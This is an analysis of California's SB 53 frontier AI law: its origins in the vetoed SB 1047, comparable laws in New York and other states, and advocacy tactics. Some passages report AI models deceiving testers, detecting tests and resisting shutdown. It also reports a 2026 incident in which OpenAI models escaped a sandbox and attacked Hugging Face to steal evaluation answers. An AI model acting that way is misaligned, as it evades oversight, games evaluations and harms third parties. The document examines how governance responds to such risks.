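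The existence of SB 53 has also affected these negotiations. In 2025, supporters of preemption offered states no federal safety rules in return for suspending their laws. A year later, Obernolte and Trahan offered rules at least as demanding as California's in many respects. Once three states had frontier AI laws, members of Congress who wanted to displace them had to explain what would replace them, and the states' texts were the obvious starting point. SB 53 was only part of the reason for this change, because the failure of the moratorium without federal rules had already shown that preemption needed a replacement for state laws.

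None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In late September, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, said their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

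## Would a law like SB 53 have passed without SB 1047?

Without SB 1047, a law like SB 53 probably wouldn't have passed by the end of 2025, but quite possibly would have within a few years. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), SB 1047 was the first bill in any US state or in Congress to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. California therefore had no earlier proposal that could have taken its place. But AI models were improving regardless of what California's legislators did, and chatbots were starting to worry voters. Either could have led to a similar law eventually.

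### How to test a cause in a single case

Political scientists who study a single event often use process tracing. They work out what evidence each possible cause would have left in drafts, dates, letters and testimony, then look for it. Stephen Van Evera named the method's best-known tests in the 1990s.

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder. Proof that the suspect was abroad rules them out, but being in town proves little because many other people were there too. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very hard to explain in any other way, such as the suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun. Finding such evidence almost settles the matter, but its absence means little because few murderers are caught like that.

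If SB 1047 contributed to SB 53, the people behind SB 53 must have used something that came out of the 2024 fight. They drew on SB 1047's text, two of its sponsors and the working group's report, so the claim passes this hoop test. There is no smoking-gun evidence that SB 1047 influenced Newsom's own decision. The same tests apply to causes independent of SB 1047.

### More capable models

In his 2024 veto letter, Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. A year later there was much more to analyse. The working group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, has a section on what had changed since the veto, and much of the evidence in it comes from AI companies' own safety tests.

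In February 2025, OpenAI reported medium risk from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting without human oversight. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Some models had also deceived their testers or detected that they were being tested. The group called these effects benign so far but thought they might foreshadow harm.

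This evidence could have changed Newsom's mind only if it appeared between the veto and the signature and someone presented it to him. Both happened, so the explanation remains possible. A memo or remark in which Newsom or an adviser said the test results had persuaded him would strongly support it, but none has come to light.

SB 53's content fits this explanation less well. Growing danger is a reason for stricter rules, but Newsom signed a milder bill than the one he had vetoed. Negotiators also weakened it between July and September 2025, although nobody had shown that the models were getting safer. The group also found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that developers needed less computing power than before to reach a given level of performance. This finding supported Newsom's old argument against size thresholds, but SB 53 still uses a computing threshold.

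The new evidence may still have made it harder for Newsom to argue that the case for a law was unproven. The companies would have published their test results even if SB 1047 had never existed. But Newsom received them in a report he had commissioned when he vetoed the bill, so the evidence reached him partly because SB 1047 was defeated.

### Chatbots, children and a presidential run

Transformer reported that by September 2025, most Americans who worried about AI were thinking about lost jobs and chatbots' role in teenage suicides, while safety researchers worried about catastrophes. If concern about chatbots had produced SB 53, the law would probably cover chatbots or children, but it has no rules specific to either. Newsom dealt with that concern separately in October 2025, when he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, and vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of them.

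General support for regulation doesn't explain the change either, because it already existed in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press cited a survey by TechEquity, an advocacy group, in which 70% of Californians supported strong AI laws. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after a poll in which Californians favoured it by more than two to one. The questions in the two polls were different, so comparing them doesn't show whether support had grown.

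Worry about chatbots could have helped a frontier AI law pass by giving legislators a popular bill to attach it to. Something like this happened in Connecticut in 2026, when Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5. This broad law bars minors from using AI companions and also requires frontier developers to give employees an anonymous way to report risks, according to Duball and White (2026) in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. California's legislators could have taken the same route without SB 1047, though Connecticut's frontier provisions cover much less than SB 53 does.

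Newsom's national ambitions explain little about why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because in both years he had reason to stand up to large technology companies and reason to want their donations. Together these motives might have led him to prefer a safety law that the largest developers could tolerate, but the legislature still had to pass one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York is the most useful comparison, because its legislature passed a frontier safety bill in June 2025 without an earlier failed attempt. But that bill was not developed independently of SB 1047, so it isn't strong evidence that California could have passed a law like SB 53 without SB 1047.

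In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), New York Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said he finished a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers. If he remembered the date correctly, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a month later cannot have prompted the bill. But by August, SB 1047 had been public for six months and had already passed California's Senate.

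Bores presented his bill as an improved version of Wiener's. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he told MIT Technology Review in January 2025, in an interview that Government Technology reprinted as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. He had left out the shutdown requirement, the new state board and the public computing cluster, but kept safety plans, independent audits and whistleblower protections.

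In March he planned fines of 5% of a model's training cost, and 15% for repeat violations, Pluribus News reported in *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*. Those were half the percentages in SB 1047. He also told the publication that AI's rapid development had made action more urgent than when Wiener introduced his bill. So capability growth did influence New York's bill, but he already had SB 1047 to work from.

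The text that passed is even better evidence of borrowing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a "safety and security protocol", defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols". SB 1047 had used the same name and the same five words. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model trained with $100 million of computing. Two drafters would be unlikely to write the same definition by chance, though they might independently choose a threshold of 10^26 operations, because President Biden's 2023 executive order had used it. The shared text is nearly conclusive evidence that RAISE drew on SB 1047. It does not prove that New York would have had no bill otherwise, since Bores had a master's degree in computer science and was already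 writing other AI bills.

If one case copied another, the two cannot count as independent evidence. Scholars who compare countries or states call this Galton's problem. New York shows that a legislature can pass a strict frontier AI bill without an earlier defeat in the same state, but California's legislature had already shown that in 2024 by passing SB 1047.

### What Hochul changed

New York's Senate passed RAISE by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker. Six months then went by before Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, acted on it. Unlike Newsom, she could agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promised to pass a second one changing it, an arrangement known as "chapter amendments". MultiState calculated in *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* that Hochul had done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

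In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of RAISE with language nearly identical to SB 53, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies and start-ups had been asking for something closer to the California law. After further negotiations, she signed RAISE on 19 December and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

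| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Name of the safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Annual independent audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
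| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None |

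RAISE thus began as a bill derived from SB 1047 and ended up closely resembling SB 53, though the amended version is still stricter in some respects. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the new office. The office can also write new rules, whereas California's agencies can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

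In her approval memo, Hochul wrote that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer suspect that she also saw SB 53's approach as less likely to provoke the industry. Singer was a lead writer of the California working group's report, so he had some stake in seeing its approach succeed, but Axios' reporting on the lobbying also supports their suspicion.

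New York's experience weakens the idea that a strict bill has to be defeated before a mild one can pass. In both states the legislature passed a strict bill at the first attempt and the governor wanted a milder one. Hochul negotiated a milder version before she signed. Newsom could only sign SB 1047, veto it or let it become law without his signature, so California needed a second bill to reach a similar compromise. With Hochul's powers, he might have cut SB 1047 down to something like SB 53 in September 2024.

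Hochul's bargaining was easier because SB 53 already existed. She could borrow a text that another Democratic governor had signed and that large developers preferred. Without it, she would have had to negotiate a milder text from scratch or veto the bill. Newsom had no such text to borrow when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. New York's final law therefore depended partly on Newsom's veto, through SB 53, even though Bores's first draft did not.

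### Frontier bills in other states

After SB 1047, legislators in at least eight other states introduced bills that dealt with frontier models. The table gives the main ones.

| State | Bill | Main features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | RAISE Act | Drew on SB 1047, then on SB 53 | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Follows SB 53 and RAISE; adds annual independent audits | Signed July 2026 |
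| Connecticut | SB 5 | Broad AI law; frontier developers must let employees report risks anonymously | Signed 2026 |
| Michigan | H.B. 4668 | Safety plans, whistleblower protection and annual independent audits | Not enacted by October 2026 |
| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | Reproduces SB 53's text | Not enacted by October 2026 |
| Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah | LB1083, HB 1898, H.B. 286 | Start from similar rules and add to them | Not enacted by October 2026 |

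The outcomes in the last three rows are based on the conservative think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which lists only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier oversight laws. It leaves out Connecticut, presumably because that state's frontier provisions are so limited. The descriptions of the Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills come from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

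Some of these bills came too early to have copied SB 53's transparency rules. Bills on frontier models were already before the Illinois and Massachusetts legislatures in March 2025, when SB 53 was still about whistleblowers and CalCompute. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the Illinois and New York proposals of that period included published safety plans and annual independent audits. SB 1047 had contained both, though audits are common in regulation and the drafters could have taken the idea from elsewhere.

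Michigan's bill is the best sign that interest extended beyond Wiener's allies, because a Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced it. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in 2025 that her bill, RAISE and SB 53 focused on transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. If they are right, legislators in other states learned from California's fight, and the 2024 bill made mild laws more likely outside California as well as inside it.

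The later bills are less useful for this question because so many of them copied SB 53. The clearest success among them is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. SB 315 requires independent audits, which SB 53's negotiators had removed from their bill. That requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois shows that a state could pass a stricter law than SB 53 without an earlier veto, but only after California and New York had made the basic rules familiar.

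Connecticut also reached a compromise after earlier AI bills failed. Its Senate passed AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but the House did not take them up after Governor Lamont threatened a veto, LexBlog reported. Lamont eventually signed a different framework from the one that nearly passed in 2024. Compromise after a veto threat appears to be common in state politics, so SB 1047's history may be less unusual than it looks.

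An independent case has to come from outside the United States. The European Union reached political agreement on its AI Act, the basis for its later code of practice, in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Zhang and colleagues describe governments as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic AI risks and how to manage them. That description is fair for Europe and China, but not for California and New York, where legislators copied each other's words. The European example shows that lawmakers could arrive at requirements for safety plans and incident reports without SB 1047. It is much weaker evidence that a California governor would have signed such requirements into law by 2025, because the EU has more power over its internal market than any state has over AI, and it has no governor to veto its laws.

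### How much of the outcome could SB 1047 explain?

SB 1047 could have helped or hurt the chances of a law like SB 53, but a formula can still give a minimum for how much of the outcome it explains. Let p be the probability that California passes such a law by some date, given SB 1047's history, and let q be the probability without that history. If events played out many times, each time both with and without the history, a law would sometimes pass only with the history and might sometimes pass only without it. The share of the first kind of case minus the share of the second equals p − q, so the first share must be at least p − q.

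A law passes in a fraction p of the runs with the history and a fraction q of the runs without it. If the history did not lower the odds overall, at least (p − q)/p of the laws that pass with the history exist because of it. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.3, this minimum is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. If q is 0.6, it is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. The share equals the minimum if the history never prevented a law that would otherwise have passed, and exceeds it if the history sometimes did.

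All the probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Chance without SB 1047's history (q) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 87% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.6 | – | 20% | 33% |

The dash marks a combination in which SB 1047's history lowered the odds of a law, so the formula gives no useful minimum. When q is low, the answer hardly depends on p. Someone who thinks California had a 10% chance of passing such a law without SB 1047 should give the bill most of the credit, whether its actual history made a law fairly likely or almost certain. The important disagreement is over q, which is also harder to estimate than p.

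The calculation needs a value of p from before the histories with and without SB 1047 diverge, which means early 2024 if the question is whether SB 1047 mattered at all. Dean Ball's 75% forecast is too late to use because he made it in early September 2025. By then Wiener had written SB 53, the working group had reported, the Senate had passed an early version of the bill, and Congress had dropped its proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

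Suppose that someone in early 2024 would have seen a 50% chance of events reaching the point where Ball made his forecast. Multiplying that by his 75% gives a p of 0.375, ignoring any other route to a law. With q at 0.3, the minimum share falls from 60% to 20%. For the broader question, p could be higher than 0.375, because Ball was forecasting only that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. Newsom had until mid-October to sign it, and a similar bill could have passed in 2026.

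The deadline affects q even more. For a law by the end of 2025, p might be 0.5 and q 0.1, which gives a minimum of 80%. For a law by the end of 2027, p might be 0.9 and q 0.6, which gives 33%. These numbers are also invented, but the minimum plausibly falls with a later deadline, because AI models keep improving and other states' laws give California more to copy. SB 1047 is therefore more likely to have determined when California got its law than whether it got one.

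### If Wiener had never introduced SB 1047

Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had no bill to veto and no reason to commission the working group's report, and Bores would have had no criticism of SB 1047 to learn from. A California legislator who wanted a frontier law in 2025 could still have drawn on companies' published safety policies and their worrying test results. But California's legislators introduce most bills by February, before most of those results appeared and before the EU finished its code in July. Someone would have had to take up the subject early or rewrite another bill late in the session. That makes a law by the end of 2025 unlikely, with q perhaps nearer 0.1 than 0.3.

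The main objection to such a low figure is that Wiener might have introduced a modest transparency bill in 2024 instead. Newsom endorsed safety protocols in his veto letter, so he might have signed it. Nobody knows how likely Wiener was to begin with a modest bill, but his record on housing suggests he prefers to begin with ambitious ones. If he had been as likely to introduce a modest bill as nothing, q could easily be 0.3 or more.

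### If SB 1047 had died in committee

If the Assembly Appropriations Committee had held SB 1047 in August 2024, Wiener would still have had his text, most of his allies and a public argument to build on. Given his habits, he would probably have returned with another AI bill in 2025. Bores would probably have kept working on his own draft. A law would therefore have been more likely than if Wiener had never tried.

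But Wiener would have known less about what Newsom would accept, and he would have had no promise in a veto letter to hold the governor to. He might have brought back another strict bill and had it vetoed in 2025 instead. Comparing this history with the real one isolates the joint effect of the legislature's approval and Newsom's veto. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, that effect would account for at least 40% of the outcome, compared with the 80% for the whole history of the bill when q is 0.1.

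### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

If SB 1047 had become law, California would have had SB 53's main duties a year earlier. If "a law like SB 53" means a law with at least those duties, q is close to 1, falling short only because a court could have struck SB 1047 down or Congress could have overridden it.

On this definition, the veto probably made such a law less likely. SB 1047 needed only Newsom's signature when he vetoed it, and nobody had yet written a replacement. The veto could have improved California's chances of having these duties in force only if a court or Congress was more likely to block SB 1047 than its replacement was to fail. For example, if a replacement had a 50% chance of success, the veto would have helped only if SB 1047 had less than a 50% chance of surviving.

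## What does the case imply for advocates' tactics?

How advocates would try to repeat SB 53's success depends on why they think it happened. The table lists the tactic each explanation suggests, what must be true for the tactic to work, and what advocates lose if that isn't true.

| Why SB 53 passed | Tactic | Assumption | Cost if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom had refused a larger request | Ask for more than you expect to get | Officials soften after refusing and stay that way until the next bill | A lost year, and opponents who have had practice |
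| SB 1047 left a text, allies and promises | Return with a revised bill | Allies stay in office, and supporters learn more from the fight than opponents do | Years spent on a proposal that was never going to pass |
| The working group gave Newsom a reason to sign | Seek an official inquiry | The experts favour action and finish while a bill is ready | An unfavourable report that opponents can quote for years |
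| SB 53 demanded little | Begin with disclosure | Later legislators will strengthen a mild law | A weak law and nothing more |
| Anthropic helped and endorsed the bill | Win over one company | Its support sways the governor or divides the industry | Concessions in return for an endorsement that changes nothing |
| Outside events changed the politics | Prepare a bill and wait | The event comes soon and does limited damage | The harm comes before the law |

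Wiener and his allies used several of these tactics between 2024 and 2025, so their success does not show which ones mattered. The evidence is weakest for asking for too much on purpose, because the door-in-the-face effect fades quickly and a vetoed bill takes months to return. This tactic would also be hard to organise, because staff, sponsors and friendly legislators have to work on a bill for most of a year, and few would do so for one its author expected to lose.

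The outcome of an official inquiry is hard to predict, and SB 1047's supporters misjudged this one. Mowshowitz, a blogger who had backed the bill, took Newsom's choice of Fei-Fei Li to lead the experts as a sign that the state would regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves, which he called "the worst possible path". Some supporters would probably have stopped the inquiry in 2024 if they could have, but nine months later the experts' report was one of the best arguments for SB 53.

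Working with companies can change what advocates ask for. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the bill's narrow whistleblower rules to the San Francisco Public Press, saying his group took AI companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. He may have been right about how to balance those worries against protection for whistleblowers. But the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, told the newspaper that the final protections disappointed them. Both groups had supported an early draft.

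### When to start with an ambitious bill

Advocates must choose whether their first bill will ask for more than they expect to get or begin with disclosure. The more ambitious bill can be the better choice even if a defeat never helps later bills, because it might become law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that advocates value a strict law at 10 points and a mild one at 3. If they begin with the mild bill, it has a 60% chance of becoming law, so this approach is worth 1.8 points on average. If they begin with the strict bill and lose, they can return with the mild one, but the fight has hardened opponents and cut its chance to 40%, so it is now worth 1.2 points. If s is the chance that the governor signs the strict bill, beginning with that bill is worth 10s + 1.2(1 − s) points on average. This is the better choice when s is above about 7%.

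This calculation leaves out the harm from a year's delay and the chance that a mild law later becomes a strict one. If that chance were 50%, a mild law would be worth 6.5 points instead of 3, and starting with a strict law would make sense only if s were above about 18%. Advocates who believe that mild laws tend to become stricter should therefore be more willing to start with one.

### Advice from a critic and from Carnegie

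In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, Dean Ball (2024) thought Newsom had been wise to reject a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". He pointed out that one major provision, which required data centres to identify their customers, had attracted almost no debate because the bill contained so much else. He suggested that safety advocates work separately on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and bet that serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible.

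SB 53's supporters began roughly as Ball advised, with a bill mainly about whistleblowers, but departed from his advice in July 2025 by expanding the bill. After negotiators removed the audits, the law contained two of Ball's three pieces, and legislators took up the third separately. In June 2026, two of them were promoting bills to set standards for independent assessments of AI (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*). California now has laws that create a certification system for AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), but they do not yet require anyone to audit a model.

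Ball's warning against a broad alliance was partly a reply to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a bill that also covered the concerns of unions and actors. Ball admitted that this might work and might even be easier. SB 53's supporters recruited unions and parents' groups but kept those groups' issues out of the bill, an approach Ball had not considered. This gave them more allies without giving opponents more to attack.

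Ball and Mowshowitz both feared that Newsom's veto letter would lead to rules for each use of AI, because he had complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used the models. Mowshowitz thought the letter hid the real reasons for the veto, and that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a more comprehensive bill. Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 supports this view, since that bill also ignores how people use models and puts its heaviest duties on fewer companies. Advocates who had taken his letter literally might have written a much broader bill and lost again. Negotiating with his staff was a better way to learn what he would accept.

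A week after Ball, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, drew four lessons for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace:

- Both sides should be explicit about the trade-off. Opponents should say how likely and how severe they think the harms are, and supporters should say how far they would restrict development.
- Future bills should keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, which lets companies experiment above a mandatory minimum of transparency and care.
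- Everyone should remember that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary injury law, so the debate should be about standards for meeting that duty more than about new liability.
- Independent audits deserve another try, because they could help such standards develop.

Senator Scott Wiener followed the second lesson in name. When he expanded SB 53, his office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new text built on the working group's "trust, but verify" approach. Kohler and Klaus had used that phrase five months before it appeared in the group's draft report, and Carnegie's president at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was one of the group's leaders, so their article may have influenced the group. But negotiators later cut much of the verification from the bill. SB 53 followed the third lesson by adding no liability and leaving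 existing law alone, but it did not follow the fourth.

Kohler and Klaus also thought SB 1047 had become a "lightning rod" partly because its original version included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed open-source developers. Wiener removed or softened these provisions in 2024, but they had already helped to mobilise opponents.

Ball wanted a narrower bill, and Kohler and Klaus wanted less argument about liability. SB 53's success fits both pieces of advice, so it cannot show which was better.

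### Would a blunter bill have done more good?

Nate Soares gave nearly the opposite advice. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people who believe this to say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound ashamed of a belief teach others to dismiss it. He also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where the discussion turned to SB 1047.

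Soares judged the bill's effect on the debate to be "somewhere between neutral and quite bad". He suspected that it had turned the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance against what they saw as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and that it had led Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi to commit themselves to doing little. He also thought it had understated the danger by implying that annual safety reports could largely deal with the problem and that nobody serious talked about extinction. He wanted a bill that named the extinction threat and was designed to prevent it, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions.

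Another commenter, who thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, disagreed, arguing that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. The commenter struggled to think of anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, least of all the companies and investors who lobbied against it. The commenter had seen opinion shift in Washington, but attributed this "almost entirely" to AI getting better.

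The two disagreed less than this suggests about whether a blunter bill would have passed. Soares recalled telling people at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have coloured his memory. They disagreed mainly about what changes people's opinions. Soares replied that congressional staff had been surprisingly receptive when he began meeting them in 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating or resisting shutdown persuaded people at least as much as rising capabilities did. He credited the people who had taken this evidence to Congress and spoken plainly about it.

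Events since then have partly supported each of them. Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill, as the commenter's argument would predict. Soares's fear that SB 1047 had hardened its opponents looks weaker than it did in 2025, both because Newsom signed SB 53 and because Cruz negotiated with a Democrat over a federal safety bill in 2026, although the talks stalled. But some opponents have stood by their position. Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that they did not regret urging the veto, though Khanna still wanted federal regulation.

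Soares had a stronger case that modest laws can mislead. In 2025 California's governor could say that the state had a safety law for frontier models, and few voters would have known how little it required. But the effect of advocates' plain speaking is hard to separate from that of AI progress, because they used each new capability or incident as evidence. When an AI system escaped control, earlier warnings helped people understand what had happened, and they then found such warnings more persuasive.

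### SB 53's first year

Supporters of disclosure laws often defend them as a foundation for later policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the belief that transparency can create the "information infrastructure" that future AI policy will need. If that is right, California should have learned things from SB 53 that it would not otherwise have known.

SB 53 failed its most important test so far, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. For most kinds of incident, the law requires a report only if there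 was harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law also excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let in outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. A mandatory audit would not have depended on the company's permission.

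Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because the bill would have required reports of some events that only raised the risk of disaster. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, because an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a fault in a test environment.

The evidence on compliance is thin. Anthropic published its safety framework before the law took effect, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Office of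 Emergency Services will not publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is monitoring compliance. But when Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, he relied on older kinds of claim. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and misled people about its safety, and he asked a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The suit supports Kohler and Klaus's point that existing law reaches AI developers. It also suggests that leaving existing remedies in place was one of the more valuable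 things SB 53 did.

### The bills that followed

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are also sponsoring AB 1. The table draws on her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and on Mowshowitz's analysis of the bill's text in *RTFB* (2026).

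| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | None required | Evaluators whom the state places inside companies |
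| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 24 hours | One hour |
| Emergency measures | Developers must be able to shut models down | None | The state can issue emergency orders |

Other legislators went further the same day. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to making AI better at AI research, delay their use of new models for that purpose, and require monthly reports that independent evaluators would check. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. White reported that another bill deals with developers' liability, which Wiener left out of SB 53.

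Some people who work at AI companies also want rules that go well beyond SB 53. OpenAI's leaders have called for strengthening the law, as Mission Local noted. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would back them, according to Mowshowitz. The commentator Roon liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its limits on the share of computing power.

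SB 53 contributed more to AB 1 than to the other bills. AB 1 could amend definitions that companies were already using and give new powers to an agency that already received reports. SB 53 also made a state official responsible for incident reports, so legislators could ask him in public why the state had not required one. The law's failure thus became an argument for a stronger one. The information SB 53 was supposed to generate mattered less. Bauer-Kahan's office says much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from voluntary disclosures.

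Events created most of the will to act. Mowshowitz wrote that a year earlier SB 27 would have been well outside the range of ideas politicians took seriously, and that this range had been "overcome by events". The hack would have caused alarm even in a state with no frontier law. AB 1 and SB 27 also carry out recommendations from the report of a second official inquiry, which Newsom's administration published in November. Soares, who had thought SB 1047 too timid, said he was heartened by the new bills.

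### Can a modest law use up the will to act?

Before the hack, SB 53 seemed to have made its supporters less ambitious. In November 2025, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he had no plans to update it. A month after the law took effect, he said it was too soon to judge and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. He was also running for Congress, which could explain his patience equally well. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

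The law also gave officials an answer to critics. When Mission Local asked about the 2024 veto after the hack, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question left out SB 53, which was "designed to be updated". The question would have been harder to answer if Newsom had signed nothing. Yet Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and his administration's November report favoured stronger rules, so he does not seem to have considered the matter closed.

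A modest law can also attract supporters who want it to stay modest. Reason Foundation, for example, valued SB 53 because it was narrow. Others supported it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, says the law should not be "the final chapter" and calls for better evaluations and fuller incident reports. Kohler and Klaus are among its 13 authors, and Ball advised them. The coalition that passes a disclosure law may therefore split over the next step, and advocates should not assume they will keep the same allies.

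SB 53's first year suggests that advocates who accept a weak law as a foundation for a stronger one should protect the provisions that reveal problems more than those that punish them. Legislators can raise a low penalty once they know that companies are misbehaving, but they may never find out without audits, broad whistleblower protection and reports of incidents that cause no injury. SB 53's negotiators gave up parts of all three, though they may have had no choice, since these were among the provisions that companies disliked most.

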